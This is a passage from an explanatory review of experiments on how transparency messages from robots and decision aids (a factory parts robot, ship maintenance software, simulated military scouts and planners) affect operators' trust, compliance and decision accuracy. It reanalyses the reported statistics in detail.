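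The comparison that gave 2.5 has the same flaw, but combining it with the first result gives an indirect estimate. Suppose that the 8.47 holds when the limit is hidden. Starting from the hidden limit and the busier colleague, removing the workload information multiplies the odds by 8.47. Removing the workload information and disclosing the limit multiplies them by only 2.5. The disclosure by itself would then multiply the odds by

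2.5 / 8.47 ≈ 0.30

This would be a substantial fall. If supervisors accepted 30% of requests when the robot's limit was hidden and the colleague was busier, they would accept 78% when the limit was hidden and they had no workload information. They would accept 52% once the robot disclosed that it had not checked the store.

However, this estimate is uncertain. A p-value of .08 implies a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 7 for the odds ratio of 2.5. Even if the 8.47 were exact, the effect of the disclosure could be a factor of anywhere from 0.11 to 0.82. If the true value behind the 8.47 were closer to 2.4, the disclosure might have no effect. The three odds ratios suggest, at most, that disclosing the limit alone lowered compliance, and none of them shows that it did.

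The number of possible comparisons is another reason for caution. Six displays can be paired in fifteen ways. Testing all fifteen pairs while keeping the overall risk of a false positive at 5% would, by the simplest correction, require p below about .003 for each. The 8.47 result meets that threshold, the 7.29 result may or may not, and the 2.5 result does not reach even the usual threshold of .05. The researchers also chose their final model step by step, removing terms and comparing versions by a score that balances fit against complexity. P-values from a model chosen this way tend to be too low because their calculation doesn't account for the search. This is normal for exploratory work, but another experiment would have to confirm the pattern.

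### Does risk change the effect of trust?

The researchers see their results as support for the idea that trust matters more when the operator perceives more risk. Chancey and colleagues tested this idea in their flight-task experiment. In the factory experiment, it predicts that the disclosure should reduce compliance more when the colleague is busier. Testing this prediction takes four displays, so that the experimenter can compare how much the disclosure changes the odds of compliance when the colleague is busier and when the colleague is less busy.

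As described in the paper, the odds ratios of 7.29 and 2.5 each compare only two displays. Neither comparison includes the display that combines the disclosure with a busier colleague, although the prediction depends on that display. On this reading, the two odds ratios cannot show that risk changed the effect of trust.

The evidence would be better under another possible reading. In a logistic regression with interactions, the interaction coefficients compare odds ratios, and researchers can easily mistake them for comparisons between two displays. If the 7.29 is such a coefficient, the disclosure's odds ratio for acceptance was 7.29 times as high when the colleague was less busy as when the colleague was busier. If the disclosure made no difference with a less busy colleague, it would have divided the odds by 7.29 with a busier one, reducing a 50% acceptance rate to about 12%. The flight-task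 experiment would lead one to expect this pattern. Under this reading, though, dividing 2.5 by 8.47 would no longer estimate the effect of the disclosure. A table of acceptance rates for the six displays would show which reading is right.

Even a clear interaction would not prove that trust was involved, because a supervisor who only compared the time lost under each choice could produce one. Suppose that refusing a transfer delays the robot by ten minutes if the main store is empty and not at all if the store has the part. A transfer takes two minutes of a less busy colleague's time and twelve minutes of a busier one's. A supervisor with no workload information assumes the average, seven minutes. A supervisor who does not know about the robot's limit assumes the store is empty, while one who has read the disclosure thinks the store is equally likely to be empty or to have the part. The expected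 delay from refusing is therefore ten minutes before the disclosure and five after it.

The table shows the expected saving from accepting in each case, along with the acceptance rates implied by the odds ratios. These rates assume that each odds ratio compares two displays and that the acceptance rate in the starting display is 30%.

| Display | Expected saving from accepting | Implied acceptance |
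|---|---|---|
| Limit hidden, no workload information | 10 − 7 = 3 minutes | 78% |
| Limit hidden, colleague less busy | 10 − 2 = 8 minutes | – |
| Limit hidden, colleague busier | 10 − 12 = −2 minutes | 30% (assumed) |
| Limit disclosed, no workload information | 5 − 7 = −2 minutes | 52% |
| Limit disclosed, colleague less busy | 5 − 2 = 3 minutes | 76% |
| Limit disclosed, colleague busier | 5 − 12 = −7 minutes | – |

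The match is fairly good. The two displays with a saving of three minutes have almost the same implied acceptance, and the two with a loss of two minutes are both lower. This proves little, because several invented time values can easily fit four rates, one of which is assumed. But the rule also predicts that, for the other two displays, acceptance will be highest when the limit is hidden and the colleague is less busy, and lowest when the limit is disclosed and the colleague is busier.

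In this example, the disclosure reduces the saving by five minutes regardless of the colleague's workload. This changes the decision only if it was close. With a less busy colleague, accepting remains worthwhile. With no workload information, the disclosure leads the supervisor to refuse. If the busier colleague lost eight minutes to the transfer instead of twelve, the disclosure would change that decision to a refusal too, and an experimenter would see it matter for the busier colleague but not for the less busy one. Risk would appear to strengthen the effect of trust, even though the supervisor had only compared the minutes saved with the minutes lost.

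### Trust and risk ratings

After the rounds, participants rated the robot and answered questions about perceived risk. Those who accepted its requests rated it as more understandable (p = .008) and more reliable (p = .004), trusted its signal more (p < .001) and perceived less risk (p = .038). The relationships were in the expected directions, but the tests probably exaggerate the evidence.

The researchers used the Mann–Whitney test, which pairs every rating from an acceptance with every rating from a refusal. Its statistic, W, counts the pairs in which one group's rating is higher, with ties counting as half. For signal trust, W was 55,450, so there must have been at least that many pairs. N ratings produce the most pairs, N²/4, when they divide evenly between acceptances and refusals, so 55,450 pairs require at least 471 ratings. The experiment had 53 participants, so each must have contributed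 about nine ratings on average, and probably more, because 471 would be enough only if acceptances and refusals did not overlap at all in trust.

The Mann–Whitney test assumes that the ratings are independent, as if 471 people had each given one. But ratings from the same person tend to be similar. A student who likes robots may give high ratings every time and accept nearly every request, and the test would count that one student as nine separate pieces of evidence.

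Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If each person gives m answers, and answers from the same person have a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)·ρ

Assuming a correlation of 0.3 among each person's nine answers, the factor is 3.4, and the 471 answers carry roughly as much information as 139 independent ones. The correction would raise the p-value for how understandable the robot was from .008 to about .15. It fits best if the difference between accepting and refusing is mainly a difference between people. If the same people instead trusted the robot more in the rounds when they accepted, comparing each person with themselves could strengthen the result. The result for signal trust is the most likely to remain significant, and the one for perceived risk looks the weakest.

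W for perceived risk was 23,378, less than half of any of the others, so the researchers probably had fewer risk ratings. This is another reason to give that result less weight. The same criticism does not apply to the odds ratios, because the logistic regression accounted for repeated decisions by the same person.

Participants rated their trust after they had decided, so it is also unclear whether trust influenced the decision or the decision influenced trust. A supervisor who has just approved a transfer may rate the robot more highly because of the approval, since few people like to think they have obeyed a machine they distrust. Asking for a rating between the request and the decision would reduce this problem, but it would draw attention to trust while the supervisor was deciding.

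Participants also filled in questionnaires on their affinity for technology and their general tendency to trust it. Neither score had a significant effect on compliance. This does not rule out an influence of dispositional trust. Each person has only one score per trait, so extra rounds add little information and the analysis depends mainly on the number of participants, which was 53. A sample of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.38 or larger. The participants were also all engineering students of similar age, who may have differed less in their attitudes to technology than the staff of a real warehouse.

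### Workload, time and performance

*How humans comply with a (potentially) faulty robot* reports that transparency had no effect on the supervisors' own mental workload. This counts against the idea that the extra information overloaded them, but only for short messages, since the fullest display added two facts to a request. A real supervisor might have much more to read, with six robots each sending their own reasons and warnings.

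Task performance and completion time varied with the level of transparency. The cause of a difference in completion time matters more than its size. A supervisor who reads that the robot has not checked the main store might usefully take extra time to look up the stock, while another might hesitate for just as long and then guess.

Performance could be more informative, depending on how the experimenters scored it. Supervisors would score higher by refusing faulty requests if the score was based on correct decisions, but might score higher by accepting them if it was based on completed orders, because the robot could carry on working with the colleague's parts. If the score also left out the colleague's orders, a supervisor could do well by taking parts from the colleague every time. A difference in performance between displays is therefore not yet evidence of more appropriate compliance.

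### Whether supervisors decided better

The odds ratios do not separate sound requests from faulty ones, so they cannot show whether supervisors made better decisions. The researchers describe the robot as systematically inaccurate because of its limited view, but they also write that its requests could be irrelevant, so some may have been sound.

Whether lower compliance helps depends on the share of requests that are sound. A fall in acceptance from 89% to 50% corresponds to the odds ratio of 8.47. If that fall applied equally to sound and faulty requests, the share of correct decisions would rise from 11% to 50% if every request was faulty, stay at 50% if half were sound, and fall from 74% to 50% if 80% were sound.

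The fall was probably equal, because the colleague's workload does not indicate how much stock is in the main store, unless the experimenters linked the two. But if soundness also depends on the colleague's lost time, the workload message gave supervisors information they needed, and the large drop in compliance could include many good decisions.

The same reasoning applies to the disclosure, if it really did lower acceptance from 78% to 52%. Suppose supervisors can't tell which requests are sound. If 20% are sound, the disclosure would raise the share of correct decisions from 33% to 49%. If 80% are sound, it would lower that share from 67% to 51%. Supervisors would do better still by refusing every request in the 20% case and accepting every request in the 80% case. When they accept about half of all requests, about half of their decisions will be correct, however reliable the robot is.

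The disclosure would have been much more useful if participants could check the main store, since it could have prompted them to consult the stock records. But the researchers describe the robot as supplying information that people cannot easily obtain for themselves, which suggests that participants depended on it for at least some of what they knew.

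## The ship maintenance experiment

In a second experiment, the same research group asked 39 engineering students to make eight decisions each about advice from software that plans maintenance on merchant ships. The group showed participants a reliability figure, a description of the risks, or both, whereas supervisors in the factory experiment never learned how often the short-sighted robot was right. Simon and colleagues reported the first results in 2022, and the group published further analyses over the next two years.

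The experiment was part of SEANATIC, a French project whose academic and industrial partners were developing tools to help mechanics and fleet managers service ships before equipment fails. ADEME, the French environment and energy agency, supported the project through a national investment programme.

### Advice on when to service a ship

A ship's crew services each piece of equipment at a set interval, and a computerised system tracks the dates. The SEANATIC software predicts the equipment's future condition and may propose a different date. In the experiment, it always proposed shortening or lengthening the interval by 30%, so a service due after 100 hours would move to 70 or 130 hours. A student who rejected the proposal kept the original date.

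The experimenters also varied how much the component mattered to the equipment as a whole. In their example, changing an oil filter matters more than cleaning a turbocharger. The 2022 paper calls this variable "complexity", but the group's later name, "criticality", is clearer.

One display showed the software's reliability, fixed at 90%. Another showed a short text on the risks to the maintenance work, the equipment and the team's schedule. A third combined the two. All three let students see the data behind the proposal. Every display included the reliability figure, the risk text or both, so the experiment lacks a baseline with neither.

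The adviser was a program on a screen, so only some of the findings are likely to carry over to robots. The acceptance rates probably would not, because students never saw the adviser drop a part or drive to the wrong station. Refusing its advice also left a workable schedule in place, whereas refusing the factory robot could leave it without parts. But like a robot's supervisor, the students had to accept or refuse a proposal based on a forecast they could not easily check. The way they weighed the adviser's reliability against the possible consequences could plausibly apply to a robot's requests.

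### Acceptance rates

The table gives the percentage of proposals that students accepted in each situation.

| Proposal | Risk text only | Reliability figure only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring forward, less critical component | 26% | 100% | 71% |
| Bring forward, critical component | 80% | 90% | 97% |
| Postpone, less critical component | 80% | 68% | 74% |
| Postpone, critical component | 31% | 95% | 48% |
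| Unweighted mean | 54% | 88% | 73% |

On average, students accepted the fewest proposals when they saw only the risk text and the most when they saw only the reliability figure. Simon and colleagues had predicted that risk information would reduce compliance and reliability information would increase it. They suggest that students who saw both used both pieces of information, since the average for the combined display lies between the other two.

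The differences between displays varied widely by situation, which the averages don't show. Acceptance was 74 points lower with the risk text than with the reliability figure when the software proposed early service on a less critical component, and 64 points lower when it proposed postponing service on a critical one. The differences were small in the other two situations, and acceptance was 12 points higher with the risk text when the software proposed postponing service on a less critical component. Acceptance with the combined display fell between the other two in three of the four situations. The exception was early service on a critical component, which students accepted most often when shown both pieces of information.

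With the risk text alone, acceptance depended on the combination of criticality and the direction of the change, and neither made much difference by itself. Students accepted 53% of proposals for less critical components and 56% for critical ones, averaged over the two directions. They accepted 53% of proposals to bring a service forward and 56% of proposals to postpone one, averaged over criticality. But they mostly agreed to service a critical component early or a less critical one late, and mostly refused the reverse. Simon and colleagues offer a similar explanation: early service makes a critical component safer, and postponing work on a less critical one is less dangerous.

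These figures are descriptive, and the 2022 paper calls for regression analysis to test them. Thirty-nine students made eight decisions each, for a total of 312, or 26 for each of the twelve percentages if the experimenters spread them evenly. With 26 decisions, a rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and a difference between two rates has a margin of roughly 25. The differences of 74 and 64 points are far too large to be chance, but the difference of 12 could easily be chance. Each student made only eight decisions, so none experienced all twelve combinations, and some of the differences may reflect which students saw which display.

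### Trust and perceived risk

After each decision, students rated their trust in the software's signal and the risk they perceived. In a later analysis, the group compared these ratings across displays, using the reliability-only display as the reference.

| Rating | Risk text only | Both |
|---|---|---|
| Signal trust | odds ratio 0.26 (p = .001) | odds ratio 0.39 (p < .05) |
| Perceived risk | odds ratio 6.02 (p < .001) | odds ratio 4.73 (p < .001) |

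For ratings, an odds ratio usually compares the odds of scoring above a given point on the scale. If half the trust ratings with the reliability figure were above some point, an odds ratio of 0.26 would put about 21% above it with the risk text, and 0.39 would put 28% above it with both. The same calculation for perceived risk gives 86% with the risk text and 83% with both.

The risk text seems to have affected both signal trust and perceived risk, which does not fit the idea that each kind of information affects a separate judgment. The combined display differed from the reliability display only in including the risk text, yet students who saw it reported much lower signal trust. They may have read a description of possible damage as a reason to doubt the advice itself. Alternatively, those who refused because of the risks may have lowered their trust rating afterwards to fit their decision.

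Adding the reliability figure to the risk text apparently changed the ratings much less. Dividing the odds ratios gives 0.39/0.26 = 1.5 for trust and 4.73/6.02 ≈ 0.8 for perceived risk, and either could be indistinguishable from no change. But average acceptance rose from 54% to 73%, a 2.2-fold increase in the odds. Students who saw that the software was 90% reliable may have accepted more of its proposals without feeling much more trust or much less risk.

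Trust and perceived risk were both related to compliance across the whole experiment (p < .001 for each). The group used the same Mann–Whitney test as in the factory experiment, and here its results can be converted into rough effect sizes. If students accepted 72% of the 312 proposals, they accepted about 224 and refused about 88, which gives roughly 19,700 pairs of one acceptance and one refusal. Trust was higher for the acceptance in about 80% of those pairs, and perceived risk was lower in about 71%, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50%. As in the factory experiment, the same person gave repeated ratings, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence. Neither affinity for technology nor a general tendency to trust it had a significant effect on compliance, which was also true in the factory experiment.

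### The effect of criticality

Simon, Rauffet and Guerin (2024) extended the analysis in *Effects of agent transparency and situation criticality upon human-autonomy trust*, where they call the reliability information "analytical uncertainty" and the risk information "environmental projections". Trust predicted whether participants complied, and its influence depended on perceived risk. Transparency, criticality and their interaction affected trust, perceived risk and compliance. In particular, environmental projections reduced compliance when criticality was high.

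In the 2022 rates, this interaction is clearer in the odds than in the percentages. For critical components, average acceptance was 93% with the reliability figure and 56% with the risk text, a drop of 37 points. For less critical components, it was 84% and 53%, a drop of 31 points. The first drop divides the odds of acceptance by about 9.9 and the second by about 4.7. Because logistic regression works with odds, it could show risk information having about twice the effect for critical components, even though a fleet manager counting refusals would notice little difference.

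The abstract of the 2024 article names transparency and criticality as the variables that changed, but doesn't mention that some proposals were to postpone service and others to bring it forward. The low average compliance for critical components with the risk text comes from the proposals to postpone. Students accepted 31% of these, compared with 80% of proposals to bring service forward. "High criticality lowers compliance" is therefore a poor summary for a designer, whose software might need people to agree to urgent early repairs.

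The group's earlier analysis also found, surprisingly, that perceived risk was higher for components of moderate criticality than for highly critical ones (odds ratio 3.21, p < .005), and that criticality had no effect on signal trust. The statistical model may explain both findings. The group began with models that included interactions, and in such a model the coefficient for criticality applies only to the reference display. If that was the reliability-only display, the result would mean that moderate criticality seemed riskier to students who had no risk text to read. Those students did accept somewhat fewer proposals for the less critical components (84% compared with 93%). The effect could differ, or even reverse, for students who had read about the risks.

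### Caution or error?

Suppose that 90% of the adviser's proposals were sound in every situation. Students who saw only the risk text accepted 54% of proposals, so they must have refused many sound ones. They would have been right 64% of the time if they refused every faulty proposal, and 44% of the time if they accepted every faulty one. The same calculation gives 63% to 83% for the combined display and 78% to 98% for the reliability display. On this assumption, the students with only the risk text must have made more mistakes than those with only the reliability figure.

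But a student who saw only the risk text did not have the 90% figure on the screen. The group describes the software's reliability as known to participants, and a student who had seen the figure in one situation could remember it in the next. A student who had not yet seen it, or had forgotten it, might reasonably have assumed that a new forecasting tool was wrong much more often.

Software that usually forecasts correctly can still make proposals that are not worth accepting. If it is right 90% of the time and a supervisor cannot check it, the supervisor should accept a proposal unless the harm from wrongly accepting would be more than nine times the benefit from rightly accepting. Postponing an oil change might save one filter and an hour of work, while a mistake could damage the engine. The harm could easily be more than nine times the benefit, so the 69% who refused to postpone critical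 work may have been right, even if the software's forecasts were usually correct.

The refusals of early service on less critical components are harder to defend. If the software is wrong, the crew cleans a turbocharger sooner than necessary. That takes time and may disrupt the schedule, which the risk text covered, but refusing would be justified only if this harm were more than nine times the benefit of a necessary early cleaning. When students also saw the reliability figure, acceptance of early service rose by 45 points, from 26% to 71%, while acceptance of postponing critical work rose by only 17 points, from 31% to 48%. This would make sense if students refused early service mainly because they doubted the software and refused postponement mainly because of the possible damage. However, each rate is based on about 26 decisions, so the difference between the two increases could be due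 to chance.

The experiment could have settled the matter if each proposal had a correct answer. The 2022 paper counts acceptances, but does not classify any proposal as right or wrong or report how accurate students' decisions were. Students saw the 90% figure on a display, but eight proposals cannot be exactly 90% correct, and if each had an independent 10% chance of being faulty, a set of eight would contain no faulty proposal 43% of the time. Students therefore had little chance to test the figure against experience, even if the experimenters had told them how each decision turned out.

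Simon and colleagues write that information about risk did more than information about reliability to create appropriate trust, but this claim has little support because there were no correct answers. Students distinguished more between situations when they had the risk text, but there is no way to tell whether they did so correctly. The reliability display did best at matching acceptance to reliability, with 88% acceptance of advice described as 90% reliable, though such matching is a poor standard for appropriate trust.

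*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) examined the accuracy and timeliness of operators' decisions and how often operators verified the automation's advice. Verification rates would be a useful addition to the ship experiment because they would help distinguish the caution of a student who refuses after examining the forecast data from that of one who refuses as soon as the word "damage" appears.

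### Two effects within one level

Level 3 of the SAT model includes both the reliability figure, as a measure of uncertainty, and the risk text, as a prediction of outcomes. Yet average acceptance was highest with the reliability figure alone and lowest with the risk text alone. Simon and colleagues conclude that the two should be studied separately.

An experimenter who treated level 3 as a single package could miss both effects. The ship experiment had no display without reliability or risk information, but its averages give a rough idea of what one might have shown. Suppose that each piece of information multiplies the odds of acceptance by the same factor whether or not the other is present. The odds with neither piece would then be

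(odds with risk text × odds with reliability figure) / odds with both = (1.19 × 7.51) / 2.64 ≈ 3.4

which is an acceptance rate of about 77%. The reliability figure alone would raise acceptance by 11 points, to 88%, and the risk text alone would lower it by 23 points, to 54%. Someone who compared the display without level 3 information to the one with both pieces would find a change from 77% to 73%. In an experiment of this size, that would look like no effect. The 77% is an extrapolation, and the real rate could be quite different, but the cancellation does not depend on the exact number.

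Even splitting level 3 in two would not make the results fully predictable. A reliability figure of 90% is reassuring, but 55% would probably have reduced acceptance. A risk text could likewise say that little would go wrong. The experiment compared one reassuring number with texts about possible harm, so it better supports a claim about those messages than a general law that reliability information raises compliance and risk information lowers it.

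Level 3's mixture of uncertainty and consequences may help explain inconsistent results elsewhere. Studies could easily disagree about level 3 if some gave operators mainly information about uncertainty and others mainly information about consequences. A review of earlier studies by Australia's DST Group, a defence research organisation, found that the highest level of transparency did not always produce the best outcome, and that the studies had not established what type of information operators should receive. In one of those studies, adding uncertainty information lowered participants' ratings of the system's usability.

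### Adapting the display to the situation

A fixed display may not be the best choice if the same text can be decisive in one situation and nearly irrelevant in another. At a conference in October 2024, the group proposed that human–machine cooperation should include ways of adapting transparency (Simon, Guerin and colleagues, 2024, *Integrating agent transparency adaptation mechanisms into Human-Machine Cooperation*). Simon had finished a doctoral thesis on transparency and trust in industry a year earlier.

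Adaptive transparency means the system changes what it discloses as circumstances change. For example, the maintenance software might show only its reliability for a routine cleaning, but add a full description of the risks when it proposes to postpone work on the engine. This would save the supervisor reading time, but the designer has to choose what the adaptation should achieve.

Designing displays to maximize compliance would be dangerous. In the ship experiment, picking the display with the highest acceptance in each row of the table gives an average acceptance of 93%. For proposals to postpone work on a critical component, a designer following that rule would show the reliability figure and leave out the risk text, because people who read the risk text tend to refuse. The supervisor would then not see a description of the possible damage when that damage is most serious. A rule based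 on correct decisions might choose the opposite display, but a designer cannot derive such a rule from this experiment, which did not score decisions as correct or incorrect.

Supervisors used to seeing the risk text only for serious cases may also take its absence to mean that the proposal is safe. This reliance is justified only if the system can detect serious cases. A myopic system might omit the warning because it lacks the data that would have triggered it. A fixed display avoids this problem but gives supervisors more to read.

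The group does not seem to have published a test of adaptive transparency since proposing it. A fair test would compare the adaptive display with one that always shows everything, because beating a sparse display would only show that the extra information helps. It would also need faulty proposals in every situation, and some cases where the system misjudges how critical the component is.

Another approach is to let the operator choose the level of transparency. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, studied whether people who control uninhabited vehicles with a decision aid should have this choice. Researchers call such a system adaptable because the person adjusts it, whereas an adaptive system adjusts itself. An operator who can open the risk description at any time is less likely to assume that a proposal is safe because no warning appears,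 but has to realise that the description is worth opening. In the ship experiment, students would have had to look up the consequences of postponing an oil change after reading that the software was 90% reliable. Of the students who saw only that figure, 95% accepted the postponement.

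## Simulated military teams

In the factory and ship experiments, the researchers counted acceptances but did not score decisions as right or wrong. US Army researchers and their university partners have run simulations in which they could score decisions, because they knew whether a simulated building contained a gunman. Few of their participants were soldiers, and nobody was in danger.

### Explanations from the robot's own decision model

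In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a simulated robot and a human teammate search a foreign town together. The robot scans each building with a weapons sensor, a camera that detects gunmen and a microphone that picks up conversations. It then declares the building safe or dangerous, and the teammate decides whether to put on protective gear before going in.

The robot chooses its declaration by solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical description of a problem in which the decision maker has to infer the true state of the world from imperfect signals. The robot turns its sensor readings into a belief about the danger, works out the likely results of each declaration and picks the one with the highest expected reward. Wang and colleagues wrote sentence templates for the parts of this model. The software fills in the current values, so nobody has to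 write an explanation for each building in advance.

| Part of the model | Content in the search task | What the robot can tell its teammate |
|---|---|---|
| State | Whether the building contains a threat | How confident it is in its assessment |
| Actions | Declaring the building safe or dangerous | Its declaration |
| Transition probabilities | How likely each declaration is to end in injury | The chance of injury without protective gear |
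| Observations | The current sensor readings | What each sensor did or did not detect |
| Observation probabilities | How often each sensor is wrong | How often the camera misses gunmen |
| Rewards | The value of finishing, of the teammate's health and of time | The danger it expects and the delay the gear would cause |

An invented example shows how a faulty robot can produce a useful warning. Suppose a third of buildings contain gunmen, so the odds of danger are 0.5. In the robot's model, the camera detects gunmen 95% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clear image multiplies the odds by 0.05, and the robot declares the building safe with 98% confidence. Suppose the microphone also picks up hostile talk, which is six times as likely in a dangerous building. The odds rise from 0.025 to 0.15, a 13% chance of danger. If the robot treats an injury as five times as bad as the delay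 from protective gear, it still declares the building safe, but its confidence falls to 87%.

If the camera is broken, its clear image provides no evidence. The true odds of danger are 0.5 × 6 = 3, a 75% chance. The declaration is badly wrong, but the drop in confidence from 98% to 87% gives the teammate a clue, because the robot tends to be less confident when its sensors disagree. The warehouse robot's standing notice about the main store gives no such clue.

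### A scout with a faulty camera

Wang and colleagues compared six versions of the robot, combining two levels of ability with three kinds of message. The more able robot was always right, while the less able one had a faulty camera and sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. The researchers put its error rate at 16.7%. At each level of ability, one version gave only its declaration, another added its confidence, and the third added what its sensors had detected.

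The researchers recruited 160 people through Amazon's online job marketplace and analysed data from 140. Each person worked with one version of the robot on three missions of eight buildings. Putting on the gear and taking it off took 30 seconds each. A person who entered a dangerous building without it was "killed", and the team had to search the whole town again.

Explanations made no significant difference with the able robot. People followed 93.4% of its recommendations without an explanation, 87.8% with a confidence figure and 93.0% with sensor observations. Because the robot was always right, these are also the percentages of correct decisions. Explanations made a large difference with the less able robot.

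| Less able robot | No explanation | Confidence | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| *Implied acceptance of sound recommendations* | 78% | 96% | 91% |
| *Implied acceptance of faulty recommendations* | 57% | 28% | 34% |

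The last two rows are estimates. Compliance (C) and the share of correct decisions (D) both depend on how often people accept sound recommendations (c₁) and faulty ones (c₀). If the robot's reliability r is known, the two formulas can be solved together:

c₁ = (C + D − (1 − r)) / 2r

c₀ = 1/2 + (C − D) / 2(1 − r)

When one in six recommendations was faulty, both types of explanation seem to have raised acceptance of sound recommendations and lowered acceptance of faulty ones. The change in overall compliance was not statistically significant.

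The estimates are rough because teams that failed had to search the same buildings again, which may have changed the mix of sound and faulty recommendations. Whatever the mix, compliance can be higher than the share of correct decisions only if people accept more than half of the faulty recommendations. It was higher among people without explanations, so they must have accepted more than half. Among people with explanations it was lower, so they must have accepted fewer than half.

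Someone who always obeyed the less able robot would have been right about 83% of the time. People with explanations did better than that, while people without them did worse, partly because they refused many sound recommendations.

People who received confidence figures trusted the less able robot almost as much as the perfect one, with average ratings of 6.15 and 6.18. If calibration means matching overall trust to overall reliability, their trust was poorly calibrated, yet they made good decisions. Wang and colleagues suggest that they trusted the faulty robot because its explanations made it more useful. A general trust rating can therefore fail to show whether supervisors know when to doubt a particular recommendation, which is what matters most to them.

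The researchers varied the robot's ability independently of its explanations, so they could show that explanations helped mainly when the robot made mistakes. Each type of explanation was better than none, but no robot gave both, so the experiment cannot show whether a supervisor who already has a confidence figure would gain anything from the sensor readings. Participants also learned, when they entered each building, whether the robot's declaration was right. They could use this feedback to work out which confidence levels or sensor conflicts to worry about, so a supervisor without it might benefit less from the explanations.

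### Appearance and apologies

In the 2018 follow-up *Is It My Looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues tested whether a robot's appearance or its response to its own errors would change the effect of an explanation. They recruited 61 participants from a US military school, though their counts of men and women add up to only 53. Each participant completed eight missions, and in each mission the robot assessed 12 buildings correctly and 3 incorrectly.

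The robot looked like either a dog or a machine on wheels. It either stated its confidence or gave no explanation. After an error, it either said nothing or admitted the mistake and promised to update its algorithms when it returned to base. Every participant worked with all eight combinations, and the researchers presented each as a new robot.

This time the team lost three minutes for an injury and 40 seconds for putting on and taking off the gear. The team had ten minutes to search 15 buildings, and using the gear at every building would have taken all ten. Counting only lost time, entering without gear makes sense if the chance of danger is below 40/180, or 22%. A participant who believed the robot's figures should therefore have put on the gear whenever the robot reported less than 78% confidence that a building was safe. Participants told only that a building was safe could not apply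 this rule.

Confidence figures reduced compliance from 89.3% to 78.9% and raised correct decisions from 69% to 85.1%. If a decision counted as correct only when it matched the actual danger, the same formulas imply that people without explanations accepted about 86% of sound recommendations and nearly all faulty ones, while people given confidence figures accepted about 90% of sound recommendations and about 35% of faulty ones.

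When the faulty robot gave confidence figures, average compliance was higher in the 2016 experiment and lower in the follow-up, but decisions improved in both. Without these figures, the online workers had apparently been too ready to refuse sound recommendations, while the military students had accepted nearly everything, so a good explanation need not change both groups' compliance in the same direction. The threat of having to restart the whole town may have made the online workers more suspicious, but the two groups differed in too many ways to be sure.

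Wang and colleagues treat the 78.9% compliance rate as a sign of calibration because it is close to the robot's 80% reliability, but the rise in correct decisions is better evidence of calibration.

The explanations also made participants worse at identifying which of the robot's components needed repair. They scored 0.414 out of 1 without explanations and 0.275 with them, even though they reported understanding the robot better with explanations. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who had a confidence figure used it to decide and stopped wondering where it came from. This works as long as the figure is informative. If a second sensor failed and the robot began making confident mistakes, these people might be slower to notice and less able to tell a technician what had gone wrong.

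The robot's appearance made a significant difference to trust only after the first mission, when trust averaged 4.39 for the machine-like robot and 3.58 for the dog. Admitting errors had no significant overall effect on trust, compliance or correct decisions. When the robot gave no explanations, trust was slightly higher if it admitted its errors (3.13 compared with 2.86), but the evidence that this depended on the lack of explanations was borderline (p = .054). Participants moved on to a new robot after each mission, so no robot had a chance to keep its promise.

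Since the researchers varied appearance, explanation and admission of error independently, they could separate the effect of the confidence figure from the effects of the other two. The experiment is less informative about whether experience eventually outweighs messages, because participants had only 15 buildings in which to learn about any one robot, whereas a warehouse supervisor might work with the same robot for years.

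### Adding levels to a planner's advice

Mercado, Rupp, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, studied a fault more like the warehouse robot's than the sensor faults in the reconnaissance experiments. Participants directed a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles, and a software agent recommended a top plan and a second choice for each mission. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

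An operator who has this outside information can compare it with the agent's reasons and find the gap, as a warehouse supervisor with the stock records could.

Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. Their performance, trust in the agent and ratings of its usability all rose with transparency, while their workload and response time did not. Mercado and colleagues contrast this with earlier research, in which transparency improved performance but also increased workload and slowed responses.

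The agent's top plan was right in only 62.5% of missions, which left operators plenty of room to improve on always accepting it. To do so, operators have to refuse bad plans at more than 1.7 times the rate at which they refuse good ones. With a robot that is right 80% of the time, they would have to refuse bad plans at more than four times that rate. The same display might therefore be less valuable with a better planner, because there would be fewer errors to catch and more good plans to refuse by mistake.

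As in the reconnaissance experiments, trust rose even though the agent was wrong just as often at every level. This is less worrying because performance also rose. If only trust had risen, the display might simply have made a poor planner look authoritative.

Each level included the information from the levels below it, so the comparison supports a full display over a sparse one but does not show whether predictions would have helped without reasons. A designer also could not use it to choose between adding more detail about the planner and adding a line about a human teammate.

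### When reasons encourage complacency

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) found in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* that adding information could make people less careful. Their two experiments studied complacency, the tendency to let automation run without checking it properly. One measure was how often people accepted a wrong recommendation.

Participants supervised a convoy made up of their own vehicle, an uncrewed aircraft and an uncrewed ground vehicle. When icons on the map marked possible trouble on the route, such as a threat, dense fog or heavy traffic, a software agent called RoboLeader proposed a detour. Command informed participants by message whether the trouble was real or had cleared. At the same time, participants watched camera feeds for threats and answered questions from command.

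RoboLeader's proposals were right 66% of the time. Messages from command helped participants judge them, so participants who accepted a faulty proposal had often overlooked or misread information already on the screen. The experiments are therefore better evidence of whether people check a recommendation than of what they do when they can't.

Each participant saw one of three displays over three missions. The simplest gave only the proposed detour, the next added the reason for it, and the fullest also showed when RoboLeader had received its information. All three concern the agent's reasoning, which is SAT level 2, and the fullest adds no forecast. Wright and colleagues number the displays 1 to 3, but these numbers do not correspond to SAT levels.

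In Experiment 1, the map showed possible trouble on the current route but nothing about the detour. The researchers recruited 76 people and analysed the data from 60. Among those they excluded, nine left because of equipment failures and three fell asleep.

Giving people the agent's reasons reduced complacency. When people were also given the time of the information, they became more complacent again, performed worse, and calibrated their trust less well. Wright and colleagues had predicted that access to reasons would help up to a point and then overload people, which makes the result more convincing than if they had found the pattern by searching the data.

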